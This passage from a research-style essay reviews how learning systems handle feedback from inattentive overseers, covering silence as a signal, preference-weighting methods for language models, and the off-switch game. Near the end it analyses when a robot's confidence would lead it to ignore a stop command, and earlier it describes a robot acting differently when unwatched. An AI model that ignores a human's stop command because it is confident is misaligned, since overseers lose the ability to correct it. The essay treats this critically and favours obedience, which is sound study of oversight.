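| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Silence suggested that the dog had done something wrong in the 125 reward-focused sessions, and suggested approval only in the six punishment-focused ones. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, which often favour rewards. The balanced strategy was much more common among paid online workers.

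Loftin and colleagues model silence with two probabilities, μ⁺ for staying silent after an action the trainer considers right and μ⁻ for staying silent after one the trainer considers wrong. If the trainer misjudges a share ε of actions, the probability of silence is

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong action.

With μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that an action was wrong by about six, whereas an algorithm that treated silence as approval would lower those odds.

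This reversal is unlikely for drivers, who can only intervene or do nothing and so have no way to reward the system. It is more relevant to software with buttons for both good and bad answers.

One of the researchers' algorithms infers the trainer's strategy during training. It checks whether silence tends to follow right or wrong actions in situations where explicit feedback has already made the right action clear. In a study where 26 people completed at least one session, the dog learned the whole task in half of the sessions with this algorithm, significantly more often than with a version that ignored silence.

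A similar check might detect disengagement. If an overseer starts letting through actions they previously corrected, their silence has become less informative. The published model assumes one strategy per session, so it would have to allow the strategy to change partway through. It would also have to allow for overseers who change their minds about what counts as an error.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) seems to offer evidence for treating silence as approval. The researchers asked 26 people to judge the moves of a Pac-Man character in recorded games. People stayed silent about 30% of the time, and the learner did best when it treated these silences as approval, even when the researchers had told people that silence would count as disapproval.

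However, the recorded moves were better than random ones, so a learner that approved every move also did better than one that disapproved of every move. The benefit may have come from the quality of the moves rather than from what people meant by their silence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other tasks to find out. The same problem arises with any reliable system, because its unchecked actions are usually right too.

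Trainers may also reduce their praise deliberately as a learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is useful because it saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a clear end to training. A learner that mistook the drop for disengagement would discount silence that meant the trainer was satisfied.

### Learning while the teacher is away

Besides discounting feedback, a robot can respond to inattention by behaving differently when nobody is watching. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, trained a robot to push a cup across a table. While a teacher watched, the robot divided its choices between actions the teacher had not yet seen and actions the teacher had approved. It stuck to approved actions, if there were any, when the teacher was away.

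In a simulation where the teacher watched 20 of 100 attempts, this method earned 44% more total reward than the standard one, which behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. The advantage fell to 6% when the teacher watched throughout. In a test with ten people and a real robot, the differences could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers told the robot when it had the teacher's attention, and the participants sat behind a curtain when they were supposed to be inattentive. Inattention is harder to detect when a person looks at the robot while thinking about something else. The method also relies on past approvals, so a mistaken approval could lead the robot to repeat a bad action when nobody is there to stop it.

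A follow-up paper, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), points out that earlier methods treated silence from an absent teacher the same as silence from one who was watching. The robot in this study asked for attention when it had no record of an approved action for its current situation, with a minimum gap between requests. Twelve people taught it to sort cups while copying out words by hand. They copied 77.5% more words than with the earlier method, and the robot performed as well with about half as much feedback.

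This suggests that a developer can need less attention by asking for it at useful moments. But the robot stopped asking about a situation as soon as any action there had received more approval than disapproval, so one careless click could end its questions.

### Assuming that people are too rational

Many learning algorithms assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. These algorithms assume a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at high β they almost always choose the best option. Developers often set β to 1 without measuring it.

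*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. If a person always chooses the best option, the true goal remains among the best explanations of their choices however low the learner sets β, so underestimating β only makes the learner less certain than it could be. If the person makes a mistake and the learner sets β too high, the learner can confidently rule out the true goal.

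Suppose stopping a robot late is two units of reward worse than stopping it on time. A learner that assumes β = 1 treats a late stop as about one seventh as likely as a timely one under the true goal. With β = 5, it treats the late stop as about 22,000 times less likely, so one slow reaction can make the learner infer that the person wanted the robot to continue longer. This supports discounting feedback when nobody knows how attentive the person was.

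Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and watching how well they pursued it. In a test with seven people, using this estimate improved learning from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons between two options, which people found easy. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the simulated people made many errors. A developer might therefore learn more by asking a tired overseer which of two actions is better than by asking them to demonstrate the right one.

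The researchers say it remains an open question how to estimate β in practice. Estimating it helped little when simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen. Complacency may be a similar problem, since a driver who wrongly expects the car to brake is acting on a false belief rather than choosing at random.

The model also fits passive overseers poorly. If the only options are to step in or do nothing, and stepping in is better, even a completely random overseer steps in half of the time, so no value of β from zero upwards can produce a catch rate of 30%. A more realistic model would include the effort of stepping in and the chance that the overseer never looked.

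### Reliability weights and response times in language models

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one. Several recent methods give some comparisons less weight. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the probability that the person's choice reflects their true preference. At *w* = 1 the choice counts fully, at ½ it carries no information, and below ½ the learner partly or fully reverses it.

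The method gives every comparison its own weight, and the data alone cannot determine both the weights and the preferences. It therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and lowers the weight of the minority that fit poorly. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) bases its weights on how strongly the model being trained already favours each response.

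None of these weights measures attention directly. A label can fit poorly because the rater was careless or because they noticed a flaw that others had missed. With the third approach, a model that already favours a bad response may also give too little weight to the person correcting it.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to estimate how strongly a person prefers one response over another, rather than to detect carelessness. It uses a drift-diffusion model, in which the person's leaning starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred response, with random noise, until it reaches +½ or −½ and the person chooses. The drift rate is the difference in how much the person values the two responses, and over many choices it equals the average end point divided by the average time. A quick choice therefore suggests a strong preference, which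 can't be inferred from the choice alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also use response times to learn preferences.

A quick answer can come from a clear preference or from a rater who clicks without reading. With one rating per comparison, a learner that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would misinterpret careless clicks. But a developer who discounted all quick answers would give clear preferences the least weight. Mixing in easy and difficult comparisons with known answers might help identify careless raters. An attentive rater should usually take longer on the difficult ones, while someone who isn't reading would probably take about the same time on both.

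### Objections to discounting

The most practical objection to discounting is that developers can't measure engagement well. Most of the Swedish drivers who crashed were looking at the road, and neither eye movements nor confidence reliably showed which programmers had found a defect. Speed is also unreliable, since an expert may recognise a bad command at a glance while a beginner reads it three times and approves it.

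Even with a fairly good detector of disengagement, a learner would discount feedback from many attentive people. Suppose 20% of feedback comes from disengaged people, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of the feedback from both engaged and disengaged people. Out of 100 pieces of feedback, it would flag 16 of the 20 from disengaged people and 16 of the 80 from engaged people, so half of the flagged feedback would come from people who were paying attention.

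A second problem is that useful corrections are scarce. If the passive overseer watches 1,000 actions and ten are wrong, the overseer corrects only three of them. Giving all of this person's feedback 15% of its normal weight would make those three corrections together count for less than half of one normal correction, although they may be the only evidence of the errors.

Discounting feedback can suppress sincere disagreement. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer blunt medical advice and two prefer a gentler tone. A method that judges reliability by agreement may treat the two as unreliable, although nobody is wrong. If it assigns their labels weights below ½, their preference for a gentler tone counts as support for blunt advice. Measures of engagement can also disadvantage some groups. For example, people reading in a second language may take longer, and gaze tracking may work poorly for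 people with some eye conditions.

Supporters of discounting can reply that giving all feedback full weight also assumes something, which is that a careless click is as informative as a careful judgement. People who click a lot without reading may then outweigh those who read. Ghosal and colleagues' results also suggest that trusting people too much is usually worse than trusting them too little.

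Low engagement is a good reason to discount a person's silence, but a weaker reason to discount corrections from someone who rarely makes false ones. For questions of taste, a developer could keep a rater's preferences at full weight unless the rater fails questions with clear answers, such as which of two sums is correct. Disagreeing with other raters would then not reduce a rater's weight.

### Ways to handle doubtful feedback

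| Approach | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Simple and needs little data | Does not respond to changes in attention |
| Estimated weights | Can treat corrections and silence differently | Needs known answers or several reviewers |
| Second review | Can rescue correct feedback and remove mistakes | Takes more people's time |
| Silence as missing data | Avoids false approval | Loses evidence of good behaviour |

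Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm that later researchers have often used with a fixed weight. It assumes that each piece of feedback is correct with probability *C*. If an action has received Δ more positive than negative responses, the probability that it is good is

*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ).

If *C*, the assumed probability that a piece of feedback is correct, is 0.9, two approvals give a probability of about 99% that the action is right. If *C* is 0.7, they give about 84%. At 0.5, feedback has no effect. A developer can lower *C* for a distracted teacher, but this weakens praise and criticism equally.

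Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, object that fixed weights discount good feedback along with bad. Their method, REPaIR, adjusts its trust in feedback about each action according to the best total reward the robot has achieved in an attempt that included that action. REPaIR keeps praise for an action that was part of a very successful attempt. When trust is low, it discards the praise or even treats it as criticism.

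The researchers added REPaIR to three learning algorithms and varied how much of the simulated feedback was correct. In at least five of six cases for each algorithm, REPaIR did as well as or better than most of the fixed levels of trust they tried. But it needs a correct measure of success, such as whether the robot has grasped a cup. Many tasks have no such measure, and human feedback matters less in tasks that have one.

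A developer can estimate an overseer's catch rate by planting errors, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 20 planted errors and a true catch rate of 30%, the measured rate can fall anywhere from 10% to 50%. Estimating the false correction rate also requires actions that the developer knows are right.

A second review works much better on the overseer's corrections than on the actions the overseer left uncorrected. With a 1% error rate, the passive overseer makes about 23 corrections per 1,000 actions, of which only three are right. If an independent, attentive reviewer checks all 23 and the developer keeps only those the reviewer agrees with, about 2.7 right corrections and one mistaken one remain. The share of corrections that are right rises from 13% to 73%. Finding errors among the 977 uncorrected actions is much harder because only about one in 140 is wrong, so the second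 reviewer faces the same problem of rare errors as the first.

When an overseer's engagement is unknown, it seems sensible to send their corrections for a second review and treat the absence of a correction as missing data. This discards some evidence of good behaviour, as happened with HG-DAgger, whose car weaved from side to side. A developer could recover some of that evidence by having attentive people review a small random sample of uncorrected actions. The sample should be random because the errors that overseers miss are probably subtler than those they catch.

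### Obeying a stop command

Giving a correction less weight in training is easier to reverse than ignoring a person who tells the system to stop. A developer can inspect how corrections were weighted, change the weights and train again, but if a car ignores its passenger and hits someone, nobody can undo the harm.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot that wants to help a person has a reason to let the person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person's decision. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good and the person always decides correctly, waiting is best, because the person will stop only the bad actions. But if the robot is very certain and considers the person unreliable, it may expect to do better by ignoring them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch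 Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off.

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm of 50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for one of the three overseers in the first table gives these results.

| Overseer | Average value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8.05 | +4.05 |
| Passive | 5.32 | +1.32 |
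| Clicking at random | 2.80 | −1.20 |

A robot gains 1.20 by not waiting for an overseer it correctly recognises as a random clicker, but loses 4.05 if it mistakes the attentive overseer for one. Even the passive overseer is worth waiting for, because the few interventions that overseer makes are mostly well aimed.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *G* the benefit that stopping would give up. Once the person has said stop, obeying has the higher expected value if

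*h* / *f* > (1 − *p*)*G* / (*pL*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.8, far below the factors of 18 for the attentive overseer and 15 for the passive one. Passive disengagement therefore hardly weakens the case for obeying a stop command.

The system's confidence in itself matters much more. If it estimates the probability of harm as 0.1% instead of 10%, the right-hand side rises to about 200, and under the formula it should ignore even the attentive overseer. This is a serious problem for systems that learn from silence, because errors nobody caught can make their estimate of *p* too low. Past inattention could then lead a system to ignore a person who has finally noticed something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that a system too confident in its own judgement will be hard to correct. They also show that making a system less certain than the evidence warrants reduces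 its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

The paper's model of human error probably overstates how well overseers catch serious problems. In it, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, but a driver looking at a phone can miss a pedestrian as easily as a pothole. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only new information about what the person wants.

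*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that tries to infer a person's goal from their many orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot has the right model of what people might want, the robot eventually does better by following the inferred goal than by always obeying. The possible gain is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to achieve it because the orders are less informative.

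The gain from discounting feedback can become a loss if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot considers only speed and distance, and someone orders it to take a longer route to avoid waking a baby. The robot may infer that the order was a mistake and ignore it. In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant factors were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

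Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a consideration. The robot obeys its first ten or so orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. They also found that one simple method of inferring the person's goal leads to the same actions even if the robot is wrong about how rational the person is. But this result assumes that the person is equally rational throughout, so it doesn't cover an overseer whose attention varies. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

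The main argument against strict obedience is that some people shouldn't be in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and Milli and colleagues describe a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving. These examples are good reasons to limit who can give certain commands, but the designer can set those limits in advance, without requiring the car to judge from moment to moment whether an authorised adult is paying enough attention to be obeyed.

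It also helps to distinguish a request to stop from a request to take over. A driver who asks to take over must be ready to steer, so the car may reasonably check for this and slow down while it does. A passenger who asks the car to stop doesn't need to be able to drive. Stopping at once in a motorway lane could be dangerous, but the car can still obey by pulling over at the first safe place. If the passenger turns out to have been half asleep and mistaken, the developer can leave that stop out of the training data.
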